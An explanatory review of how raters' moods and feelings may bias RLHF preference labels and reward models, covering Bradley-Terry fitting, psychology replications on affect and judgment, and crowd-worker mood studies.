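# Rater Emotion as a Hidden Variable in Preference Data for Reward Models

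## What a preference label records and how feeling can enter it

AI companies tune their chatbots partly on human judgments. A person, called the rater, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. The developer gathers thousands of these labels and uses them to adjust how the chatbot writes, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

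Developers want the label to reflect how well a response meets the task's stated criteria, such as accuracy and usefulness. But raters can be tired, cheerful or lonely, and they can enjoy one answer more than another for reasons that have little to do with those criteria. If these feelings affect the labels, they may also affect the chatbot, and most datasets contain nothing that would reveal it.

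### From a choice to a chatbot

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how it was trained in three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model stands in for the raters during this last step, so whatever it has learned from them, good or bad, influences the final model. This training changed behaviour so much that raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the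 original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

How raters interpret "better" depends on their instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response, and mostly let them interpret these ideas "as they see fit". More recent projects control the work more tightly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, judged by more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each wrote a sentence or two to justify the score.

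Training usually discards most of this detail. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce a graded choice to a binary one, chosen or rejected. "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that response to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Lambert adds that nobody outside the companies that train the latest models knows how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from other AI systems, which limits how far any finding about human raters applies to those models.

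To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has an underlying score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%.

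Fitting works in reverse, from known labels to unknown scores. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives the training penalty for each labelled pair as −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other. Over many pairs, the scores settle where they best predict raters' choices.

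Training then adjusts the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Lambert's *Lecture 2* writes this as E[r] − β·KL, where KL measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.5, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7.4. A modest difference in reward can therefore noticeably change what the chatbot writes.

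### Tone, evoked feeling and background mood

For example, a user might say that they have had a hard year and have taken up baking. Their recipe is for a 20 cm round tin, but their tin is 30 cm across, so they ask how much more of each ingredient they need. Response A contains only the correct answer, which is to multiply every ingredient by 2.25 because area grows with the square of the width. Response B includes congratulations on finding something to enjoy and a promise of a lovely cake, but its answer is to multiply the ingredients by 1.5, which will make the cake thin.

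Three emotional things are going on when a rater compares these answers, and people easily run them together.

Tone is the emotion that a response expresses. Response B would be warm and response A flat even if nobody read them. Because tone is a property of the text, anyone with the stored dataset can measure it later.

Evoked feeling, which psychologists call integral affect, is what the response causes in the rater. B's warmth may cheer one rater and strike another as gushing, so a response's tone does not determine the feeling it evokes. Evoked feeling does not always contaminate the label. A rater who works out the arithmetic may feel annoyed with B because it is wrong, and that annoyance tracks quality quite closely. The concern is felt appeal, which is how good a response makes the rater feel regardless of its quality.

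Background mood, which psychologists call incidental affect, is the mood a rater brings to the task, for example after a bad night's sleep or good news at lunch. It is unrelated to the responses being compared but can still influence the rater's judgment. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on both incidental affect and feelings caused by the thing being judged. It explains that people often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it, and may mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to it. In this account, the two sources of feeling combine into one overall reaction. A rater asked how response B made them feel may therefore report some of their earlier mood along with their reaction to B.

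### Why a uniform mood cancels

It is tempting to conclude that a cheerful rater produces distorted labels. For pairwise labels this does not follow. Write q for the score a response would get from a rater in a neutral state, and let a good mood add the same amount m to everything the rater reads. The difference is then

(q(A) + m) − (q(B) + m) = q(A) − q(B)

and m has vanished. It can vary from one rater to the next, or from morning to afternoon, and still vanish, provided that it is the same for both responses in a pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes the corresponding point about the reward model: raising both scores by a constant that depends on the prompt leaves the predicted choice unchanged.

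A feeling can bias the choice only if it acts on something that differs between the two responses. Let w be the warmth of a response and k the extra weight that a rater's feelings give to warmth. The difference in scores becomes q(A) − q(B) + k(w(A) − w(B)), and the last term does not cancel if the responses differ in warmth. The table shows this calculation for the baking answers, with invented scores.

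| State of the rater | r(A), blunt and correct | r(B), warm and wrong | r(A) − r(B) | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Good mood adds 0.8 to both | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Warmth is worth an extra 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 45% |
| Error bothers the rater less, adding 0.8 to B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Fatigue halves every score | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

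Evoked feeling is selective almost by definition, since each response evokes its own. Background mood becomes selective only if it changes how the rater compares the responses. For example, a lonely rater might value warmth more, or a contented one might check the arithmetic less. The fatigue row is different because fatigue makes labels noisier. This moves the choice closer to chance, but raters still choose A more often than not, and warmth gains no special advantage.

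The cancellation also does not cover absolute judgments, which some labelling forms include alongside the comparison. HelpSteer3's raters could mark that neither response was valid, and Wang and colleagues removed every sample in which even one rater did so. If a bad mood makes raters more likely to choose that option, it changes which pairs remain in the dataset without changing the choice between A and B. No one appears to have measured this effect, and it may be tiny.

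When absolute ratings are compared across raters, a rater's mood can reverse the ranking. Suppose answer A deserves 4 out of 5 and answer B deserves 3. A gloomy rater who takes a point off everything sees only A and gives it 3. A cheerful rater who adds a point sees only B and gives it 4. B now outranks A, though either rater would have chosen A if shown both. Mood is only one source of such offsets. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018), a study of miscalibrated reviewers, describes earlier work that tries to estimate and subtract a fixed bias for each reviewer, but cautions that there are often too few ratings per reviewer to do this.

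Some reward models learn from ratings of single responses, including three of the six main models tested in *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026). One of the paper's test sets comes from the original HelpSteer, where a single rater scored each response from 0 to 4. The paper also shows that when a model is fitted to ratings, the penalty for mispredicting them splits into two parts, one for errors in the differences between responses to a prompt and one for error in their average rating. A mood that raises every rating of a prompt's responses directly affects the second part. Having many raters per response would dilute moods that vary independently, but having only one does not.

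Pairwise comparison removes differences in how generous raters are, but it does not remove a leaning they share. If most raters warm to one response, most comparisons will favour it. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) argues for pairwise comparison but acknowledges that a bias common to the raters would affect it too.

### What the datasets leave out

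Checking for any of this would require some record of how raters felt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that strain on raters may shift reward models. They say researchers can typically see the prompt, the candidate responses and the label. Datasets often include timestamps and, less reliably, rater IDs. They usually lack direct measures of the rater's mood, attention and strain at the time of judging, as well as the history that might explain them, such as the content the rater saw earlier, hours on the task and breaks.

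Public datasets contain little that would reveal a rater's feelings. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote. The 33,000 conversations released by LMSYS (2023), the group then behind it, include an anonymised user ID and a timestamp for each vote, which is about as much rater information as such datasets provide. The 140,000 conversations from its successor, LMArena (2025), include a session ID and each vote's position in its session, so a researcher could at least look for drift over a long sitting, though about 70 percent of the votes are the first in their session. The example records in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* dataset card contain scores and written reasons, but no rater ID, time or field for mood. The reasons concern matters like whether the code followed the instructions, and a rater charmed by response B could give a similarly sober reason, such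 as its clarity.

Emotion is a hidden variable because it can influence the labels but the dataset does not record it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but is not an input to the reward model. One of its examples is a rater whose preferences depend on the day of the week. The paper proves that standard fitting aggregates over hidden contexts, ranking each response by its average chance of beating the others across all of them.

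### Four claims to test

For a rater's feelings to end up in a chatbot's behaviour, four things have to be true.

1. Feeling changes labels: raters choose differently from how they would have chosen in another emotional state, or without the felt appeal of one response.
2. The change survives averaging over many raters and many pairs.
3. The reward model learns it, and gives higher scores to whatever features the feeling favoured.
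4. Training against that reward model shifts how the chatbot behaves.

A rater's feelings can fail to reach the reward model at any step. A mood that affects both responses equally doesn't change a pairwise label. When the model is trained on labels from many raters, whether their feelings push in the same direction matters more than how strong those feelings are. Suppose neutral raters put A ahead of a warmer response, B, by 1.0, and so choose A 73 percent of the time. If three raters in ten give B an extra 1.2 for its warmth and the rest are neutral, A's share falls to about 65 percent, and a reward model that fits this share exactly will put A ahead by only 0.6. More labels from the same mix of raters will only make that 0.6 more precise. If half the raters were drawn to warmth and half were equally put off by it, A's share would be 68 percent, and the effect would be closer to ordinary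 noise.

Quality control can reduce the influence of raters' feelings or increase it. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels in each sample that agreed best with one another, which would discard a label skewed by one rater's passing mood. But suppose five raters label the baking pair. Three mildly prefer the warm answer (+1 each), while two check the sum and prefer the blunt one (−2 each). The rule would keep the three labels favoring the warm answer and drop the two from the raters who checked the sum.

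The third link depends on the text. A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it can pick up a rater's feeling only through textual features that correlate with it, such as praise, reassurance or a friendly opening. It can't learn from feelings that have no regular connection to the wording. When there is a regular connection, the model can't distinguish a response preferred for its charm from one preferred for its accuracy, because both receive the same label. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes the resulting score as a single number that combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and taste with the psychology of the person judging.

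At the fourth link, the size of the shift depends on β and on how often the chatbot already produces the favoured features. A small advantage for warmth across thousands of prompts could matter more than a large one in a few. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose much the same chain for raters under strain, but only as a hypothesis, and they have no rater data to test it.

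## Psychology experiments on feeling and judgment

Two lines of psychology experiments matter most for raters. Research on the affect heuristic concerns feelings evoked by the thing being judged. People seem to judge its separate merits partly by how much they like it overall. Research on feelings as information concerns background mood, which people may mistake for a reaction to whatever they are judging. The two lines have had very different success in large replications. An older finding, the halo effect, suggests that people often don't notice when an overall impression influences their judgments.

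### The affect heuristic

People who think nuclear power is risky tend to think it has few benefits, and the same goes for many other technologies. Yet risks and benefits often go together in reality, because societies have little reason to keep a dangerous technology unless it is useful. Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgments from their overall feeling about a technology instead of weighing the evidence on each.

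If people use feeling in place of analysis, feeling should matter more when they have little time to analyse. Finucane et al. tested this in one experiment by putting participants under time pressure, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger. This fits the theory, though hurried people may also give cruder answers for reasons unrelated to feeling.

In Finucane et al.'s other, more informative experiment, participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each participant's texts all described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-benefit text on natural gas, for example, explained that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or for running motors, which would have given a purely analytical reader little reason to change their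 view of the risk. Finucane et al. found that information about one attribute moved judgments of both, generally in opposite directions.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the original materials. They analysed data from 776 participants in the United States and 776 in the United Kingdom, enough to detect effects much smaller than the original ones. The correlation between changes in the two attributes was −0.74 in the original experiment, −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one.

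These correlations are easy to misread because they describe groups rather than individuals. Each is calculated from twelve points, one for every combination of four kinds of text and three technologies, and each point summarises how a whole group's ratings changed. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so group correlations are usually much stronger than individual ones. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) reports both for ratings of 64 activities, from playing chess to taking ecstasy. The correlation between average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.85, while the correlation within a single person's ratings averaged −0.50.

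The changes on the ten-point rating scale give a better sense of the effect's size. The table shows the replication results for the attribute that the text did not describe.

| What the text described | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

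Averaged over risk and benefit, ratings of the attribute described differed by 2.56 points between the high and low texts. Ratings of the other attribute differed by 1.15 points, a little under half as much.

The low-benefit condition was the exception. Participants accepted that the technologies were less useful than they had thought, but did not come to see them as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir much feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous. The original data seem to show the same exception. If weak feeling is the explanation, raters might give an irritating response a lower accuracy score but not do the same to a merely dull one.

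The spillover is well supported, but Efendić and colleagues acknowledge that they are still inferring that feeling causes it. Neither experiment showed that participants' feelings changed between reading the text and giving the second set of ratings. Participants may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, so that a change in one rating would change the other without any emotion. In research published in 2021, before the replication, Efendić also found that changing which examples people recalled affected their risk judgments more than changing their feelings did.

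Skagerlund and colleagues also tested whether people who rate risk and benefit together are just trying to be consistent. They had one group of Swedish adults rate only the risks of the 64 activities and another group only the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' averages was −0.86, almost exactly what it was when the same people rated both, so consistency can't be the main explanation for it. But a correlation across activities may partly reflect ordinary knowledge, since vaccination really is both safer and more useful than taking ecstasy. The experiment with the texts avoids this problem because the technology stays the same and only the information changes.

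The replication also examined background mood and evoked reactions together, which is rare. The American participants rated their current mood on two sliders, one for how pleasant it was and the other for how energised they felt. The inverse relationship was somewhat stronger among people in a more pleasant mood (p = 0.025). Because this analysis used changes in ratings, a mood that raised all of a person's ratings equally would have cancelled out, much as it does in a pairwise label. The remaining effect was selective, with mood altering how much information about one attribute affected ratings of the other.

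Efendic and colleagues suggest that people who feel good may think less carefully and rely more on shortcuts. Their evidence is thin because they measured mood rather than manipulating it, and few participants reported feeling bad. A 2014 experiment by Västfjäll and others suggests the opposite, since a bad mood strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

### Feelings as information

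Schwarz and Clore's theory starts from the observation that people do not automatically know what caused a feeling. The idea was first applied to moods, and *Feelings as information* (Schwarz, 2010) extends it to emotions, bodily sensations and the ease with which something comes to mind. For example, a person asked how satisfied they are with their life could review their work, health and relationships one by one, or they could notice that they feel good and conclude that life must be going well.

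According to a rival theory, a good mood affects judgment by bringing happy memories to mind. If so, people who learn that their mood has nothing to do with what they are judging should still judge it much the same way, because the memories are still in mind. If people instead treat mood as evidence, they should disregard it once they learn this.

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, published in 1983, reports two experiments designed to tell these apart. In the first, 61 undergraduates described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and then answered questions about their life satisfaction. Schwarz and Clore recall in *Mood as Information* how they disguised the purpose. They used a small, dark, soundproofed room, built for hearing experiments on monkeys, and told some students that it tended to make people tense and depressed. They told others that it made people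 elated, and told a control group neither. Students who had written about a sad event reported being less satisfied with their lives, unless they could blame the room for how they felt. Sadness lowered their reported satisfaction more when they believed that the room should have cheered them up.

In the second experiment in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town questioned 84 students by telephone, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. Students reported more satisfaction with their lives on the sunny days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather or said the study was about weather and mood.

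In both experiments, pointing to an outside cause changed judgments only among people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore had partly expected this, since people look for an explanation when they feel bad but seldom when they feel fine. Some annotation designs use the same technique, but if the same is true of raters, drawing attention to the source of a mood would do little to change the judgments of those in a good mood.

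Schwarz and Clore also distinguish moods from specific emotions. Anger is usually about something, and people who know what it is about are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. Moods have no obvious object, so they are easier to mistake in this way. On this view, a rater who is furious about a parking ticket may be less likely to let that feeling affect their ratings than one who has been vaguely irritable all afternoon.

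A good mood does not always produce a kinder judgment. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in a pleasant room reported more satisfaction with life but less with their own housing, presumably because the room made their housing look worse by comparison. In another, people enjoyed funny film clips more after a distressing film than after a pleasant one. The effect of mood also depends on the criterion people are using. Schwarz and Clore discuss research in which people judged how well a sad story had made them sad, and those who felt happy concluded that it had failed. A happy rater might similarly fault a condolence message for not being sombre enough.

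### Replications of the mood effect

The early experiments on mood and life satisfaction averaged only 11 people per group and typically found effects from d = 1 to d = 2.5, according to Lucas (2018) in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. Here d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the happy group would report higher life satisfaction than a randomly chosen person from the sad group about 76 percent of the time at d = 1 and 96 percent of the time at d = 2.5.

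Lucas, Yap and other researchers ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most found no statistically significant effect. The pooled effect was a d of about 0.15, less than a tenth of the earlier average. With an effect of that size, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the happy group would report the better life only about 54 percent of the time. An ordinary two-group experiment would need roughly 700 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect this small.

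There was already reason to distrust the larger figures. A mood-induction procedure can affect judgment through mood only by changing the mood, so its effect on judgment should be smaller than its effect on mood. *The Manipulation of Affect*, a meta-analysis of 874 samples, found that such procedures change people's feelings by an average of 1.32 standard deviations. Even if life satisfaction followed mood perfectly, an average induction could then shift it by no more than 1.32 standard deviations. Vividly recalling a sad event might also lower satisfaction directly, by reminding people of something wrong with their lives, but that would not be a mood effect. A d of 0.15 implies that judgments move about a ninth as much as moods do, which is far more plausible.

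An effect this small makes the misattribution finding hard to check. Showing that an effect of 0.15 disappears when people blame the room for their mood requires comparing the mood effect in two conditions. That takes about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all, compared with 61 in the original experiment.

Even larger studies have tested the weather result. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, discusses one that matched 90,000 Australian survey responses to local weather and found practically no effect on life satisfaction. Lucas and Lawless also found no effect in a sample of almost a million Americans. The difference in the 1983 experiment was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Simonsohn points out that this is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

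Simonsohn finds two possible defenses of the original experiment unpersuasive. The first is that the experiment used days chosen for their effect on mood, whereas the surveys used the whole year, and the first warm day of spring may affect mood more than one of many sunny days in summer. But the rainy days drove the 1983 result, and they came well into a wet spell, so they were much like the days before them. Lucas and Lawless also looked specifically at unseasonable weather and found no larger effect. The second defense is that survey respondents had already answered many other questions and may have attributed their mood to those. But the students who took the telephone calls had been awake for hours and also had plenty of chances to attribute their mood to something else.

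A better defence is that weather has little effect on mood. Schwarz told Simonsohn that the 1983 research was about the misattribution of mood and that the later studies did not measure mood. *The effects of weather on daily mood*, a diary study of 1,233 people, found that weather explained little of their mood on average. If a sunny day lifts mood by a tenth of a standard deviation, and judgments move by a ninth of that, life satisfaction would differ by about 0.01 standard deviations between sunny and rainy days. A simple comparison of those days would miss this difference more often than not with 90,000 responses, but should detect it with a million. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could be right even though the weather effect did not replicate.

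Some surveys do show a small effect of weather. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* (Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad) reports a statistically significant effect in two large Canadian health surveys. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of nearly 30,000 people in China, who were slightly more satisfied with their lives when interviewed on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview made no difference, so the result is less likely to be a by-product of season or region.

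The weather defence doesn't apply to the nine replications, which tested mood. Their result also agrees with a three-month study Lucas describes, in which people's mood varied a good deal while their life satisfaction stayed fairly steady.

Judgments of life satisfaction may, however, be unusually stable. People have thought about their health and their marriages before the interviewer calls, so a passing mood may have less effect on their answers. A rater has no settled opinion of a response they first saw thirty seconds ago. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, the largest with 1,065 participants, in which people's judgments matched their natural moods even on matters unrelated to themselves, such as how likely good weather was. The studies did not assign those moods, so the pattern may arise simply because people who are often cheerful are optimists. Still,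 the result is a reason not to assume that the figure of 0.15 applies to raters.

### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their men. The officers were supposed to assess physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but their ratings of these qualities were much more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. A man with an impressive bearing was also rated highly for intelligence. Thorndike called this the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a person influences ratings of their separate attributes.

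Correlated ratings are weak evidence of a halo effect on their own, because good qualities may really occur together. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in 1977 by filming two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke English with a European accent. He acted warm and friendly in one and cold in the other. Each student watched one film and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Those who saw the warm version mostly found all three appealing, and those who saw the cold one mostly found them irritating. His face and accent were the same in both films, though his mannerisms may well have changed with the act.

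The students generally denied that liking or disliking the teacher had influenced these ratings. Many who saw the cold version sincerely but mistakenly believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

Asking raters about a response's emotional appeal may not reveal how it affected their judgment. A rater who prefers a response because it is friendly may sincerely believe, and write, that it was clearer. Separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone can have the same problem, since a rater may base all three on one impression. This halo effect need not be emotional, though. A rater who notices one clever step in a proof may trust the rest of it without feeling much.

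### From ratings to comparisons of AI responses

Participants in these experiments rated technologies, their own lives or a teacher, usually one at a time on a numerical scale, and never compared two pieces of text. In the affect heuristic experiments, they read short texts but judged the technology described, not the writing.

Background mood probably affects comparisons between responses even less than it affects absolute ratings, where the pooled effect is already weak (d = 0.15). A mood that shifts the ratings of both responses equally does not change which one the rater prefers. Spillover was stronger among people in a pleasant mood, which may mean that mood can also act selectively, but this finding comes from one sample and conflicts with earlier work.

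The evidence for effects of evoked feeling is firmer, and such feeling could influence how a rater compares two responses. In the earlier baking example, response B is friendly but wrong. A rater who likes it might reward its friendliness and also come to believe that its arithmetic is probably right, just as participants who read that a technology was safe came to think it more useful. Its friendliness would then raise its accuracy score, and an instruction to ignore tone would not fully correct the label, because the rater would think they were following it.

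This should happen more often when the answers are harder for the rater to check. Time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship in the experiment by Finucane et al., although Efendic and colleagues did not attempt to replicate that part. Raters who are paid by the task, or who face a long answer on an unfamiliar subject, are in a somewhat similar position. Comparing two responses may also protect against the effect. The two baking answers give different multipliers, which gives the rater a reason to work out the correct one. Participants who read about natural gas had nothing in front of them that contradicted the text. When both responses make the same claims, or are equally hard to verify, the rater has no such prompt to check, and liking may have more influence on the choice.

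## Studies of crowd workers' moods

Researchers and companies buy many of their labels on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for a few cents each. A handful of studies have recorded how these workers feel. The workers resemble the raters who supply preference data for reward models more closely than students in laboratory experiments do, although they labelled photographs, tweets and videos rather than AI responses.

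### Mood and accuracy

Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, recruited 600 workers on Mechanical Turk, where small tasks are called HITs. Each worker first chose from nine pictures the one that best matched their mood. The researchers counted cheerful, excited, relaxed and calm as pleasant moods, and tense, irritated, sad and bored as unpleasant ones. About 74% of workers reported a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. The researchers studied workers' existing moods because they thought it unethical to put people in a bad mood on purpose.

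The workers then did one of four jobs: looking up a shop's star rating on Google Maps, judging whether a review was favourable, typing out the letters in a distorted image, or naming the animal in a picture. Some used an ordinary web page and others used a chatbot, which was either brisk and enthusiastic or slow and polite. The study measured quality as accuracy, the share of a worker's answers that exactly matched the known correct answers.

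Qiu and colleagues' headline result, that workers in pleasant moods produced work that was over 20% better, is the best case and comes from the Google Maps job done through a chatbot. With the brisk chatbot, workers in pleasant moods got 68% of answers right and those in unpleasant moods got 46%. With the polite one, the figures were 63% and 43%. They found no significant effect of mood on accuracy in the other three jobs. On the ordinary web page, workers in unpleasant moods got 76% of the Google Maps answers right, more than workers in pleasant moods got with either chatbot. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people in a bad mood may not feel like having a conversation.

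The evidence is also statistically weak. Each combination of job and interface had 50 workers, of whom only about 11 would have been in an unpleasant mood. The two significant results, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.033, came from twelve comparisons. If mood made no difference to accuracy, twelve independent tests would still produce two or more p-values below 0.05 about 12% of the time.

A 2019 experiment cited by Qiu and colleagues examined how workers react when a client rejects their work. It also relied on the workers' existing moods, and those in pleasant moods again did significantly better at finding information. Workers who had only just failed a screening test reacted worst to rejection. So poor work can cause a bad mood as well as result from one, and a worker who arrives irritated may have had their last few submissions rejected without pay.

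Randomly assigning moods would show whether mood affects work or work affects mood, and it can give a different result from asking workers how they feel. *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms*, a 2013 paper, reports three experiments on creative tasks. Workers primed to feel happy did better, while workers who reported feeling happy without priming did worse. Creative work is very different from looking up star ratings, but the result suggests that reported moods should not be treated as a substitute for induced ones.

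Even if a bad mood makes raters less accurate, the effect on a reward model depends on how they choose when they don't check. In the baking example, suppose that 68% of cheerful raters and 46% of gloomy ones work out the sum and choose the correct answer, A. If everyone else picks at random, A wins 84% of comparisons among the cheerful raters and 73% among the gloomy ones, whose labels are noisier but still mostly correct. If everyone else picks the warmer, wrong answer, A wins 68% among the cheerful raters and 46% among the gloomy ones, so the gloomy raters as a group prefer the wrong answer. The tasks that Qiu and colleagues used can't distinguish these cases, because nothing about a wrong star rating makes it appealing.

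### Mood and generosity

Many ratings have no correct answer to check against. For *Corpus Development for Affective Video Indexing*, Soleymani, Larson and colleagues (2012) paid Mechanical Turk workers 30 cents a time to watch short episodes of an online travelogue and score them on a nine-point scale from most to least boring. The main analysis covers 32 workers who each scored more than 60 of the 125 episodes. The score was the viewer's opinion, so the experiment measured the episodes' appeal and had no separate standard of quality.

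The researchers measured mood indirectly by showing workers a made-up word before each episode and asking which of seven mood words, such as "pleased", "nervous" or "passive", best expressed their reaction to it. Since the made-up word meant nothing, the choice was supposed to reveal the mood the worker was already in. The researchers took each worker's most frequent choice in a three-hour period as the worker's mood for that period.

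Workers in positive moods gave higher scores, meaning they found the episodes less boring. In a second analysis, which accounted for differences between workers and between episodes, scores also varied with mood (F(6) = 5.75, p < 0.00003). This result is very unlikely to be chance, but the F value doesn't measure the size of the effect, and with at least 1,900 scores a small effect could produce it.

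The F value also measures differences among individual moods rather than between good and bad moods, and the pattern is not simply that happier viewers were kinder. Soleymani and colleagues classed "nervous" as a negative mood, yet nervous viewers, like energetic and pleased ones, were less bored, while passive viewers were more bored. How alert viewers felt may have mattered as much as how good they felt.

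The second analysis assumes that a mood adds the same amount to every episode's score. This shift would cancel if one person compared two episodes. Soleymani and colleagues do not report testing whether mood also changed which episodes a viewer ranked higher. Their result is therefore a reason to worry about reward models trained on scores for single responses, but it provides little evidence about those trained on comparisons.

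### Carry-over from one item to the next

Workers usually label a long queue of items, and each item may affect their mood when they judge the next. In affective priming, the emotion of one item shifts the judgment of the next in the same direction. The gambler's fallacy could have the opposite effect, because someone who has just given three positive labels may feel that a negative one is due. Economists have found this fallacy in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

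In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) used an image-generating model to make faces that ranged from angry or sad to happy, and asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate each face on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. In their best-controlled experiment, some workers saw a neutral face after two to four happy faces, and others saw the same face after two to four unhappy ones.

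The results weakly suggest priming. Depending on the length of the run, 50% to 58% of the neutral faces got a higher average rating after happy faces, and 31% to 43% got a higher one after unhappy faces. But no face showed a statistically significant difference, with only about ten ratings in each condition. Some faces consistently showed the opposite effect, perhaps because a neutral face looks unhappy after a series of happy ones.

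Shen and colleagues also found that a neutral face's label correlated with the label before it, at between 0.06 and 0.13. Even at 0.13, the previous label would account for less than 2% of the variation. Priming may not explain all of that, since a worker who rates every face generously will give consecutive high labels whatever order the faces appear in. The label's correlation with the emotion that the previous face was designed to show was not statistically significant, which fits this explanation.

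Shuffling the items does not necessarily help. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues arranged each of two sets of faces in five random orders. The correlation between a neutral face's label and the run of happy or unhappy faces before it ranged from −0.19 to 0.33, and was statistically significant in four of the ten orders. If every worker sees the same random order, the effects of that order end up in the labels. The researchers recommend using several orders and giving each to several workers, so that analysts can separate the effect of an item from the effect of its position.

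For pairwise labels, a mood carried over from the last pair would often affect how both new responses seem and cancel out. Carry-over within a pair is harder to dismiss, because raters read one response before the other. If a warm response makes the blunt one after it seem a little friendlier, and a blunt response makes the warm one after it seem a little colder, the gap between them shrinks in both orders. A contrast effect, in which the second response seems less like the first, would widen the gap in both orders. Randomising the order wouldn't remove either effect, though it would stop the first position from having a consistent advantage. Shen and colleagues presented faces one at a time, so we can't tell from their data which effect is stronger in a comparison.

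### Fatigue, habit and speed

Labels can also drift for reasons that have little to do with emotion. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) describe three students, all native Setswana speakers, who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The software recorded the time of every label. After a training batch, the students labelled seven more batches over about ten weeks.

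Agreement between the students, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict. The students also sped up, with the median gap between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Runs of identical labels lengthened from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of working on autopilot.

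Rushing and carelessness do not fit the timing of the drop in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

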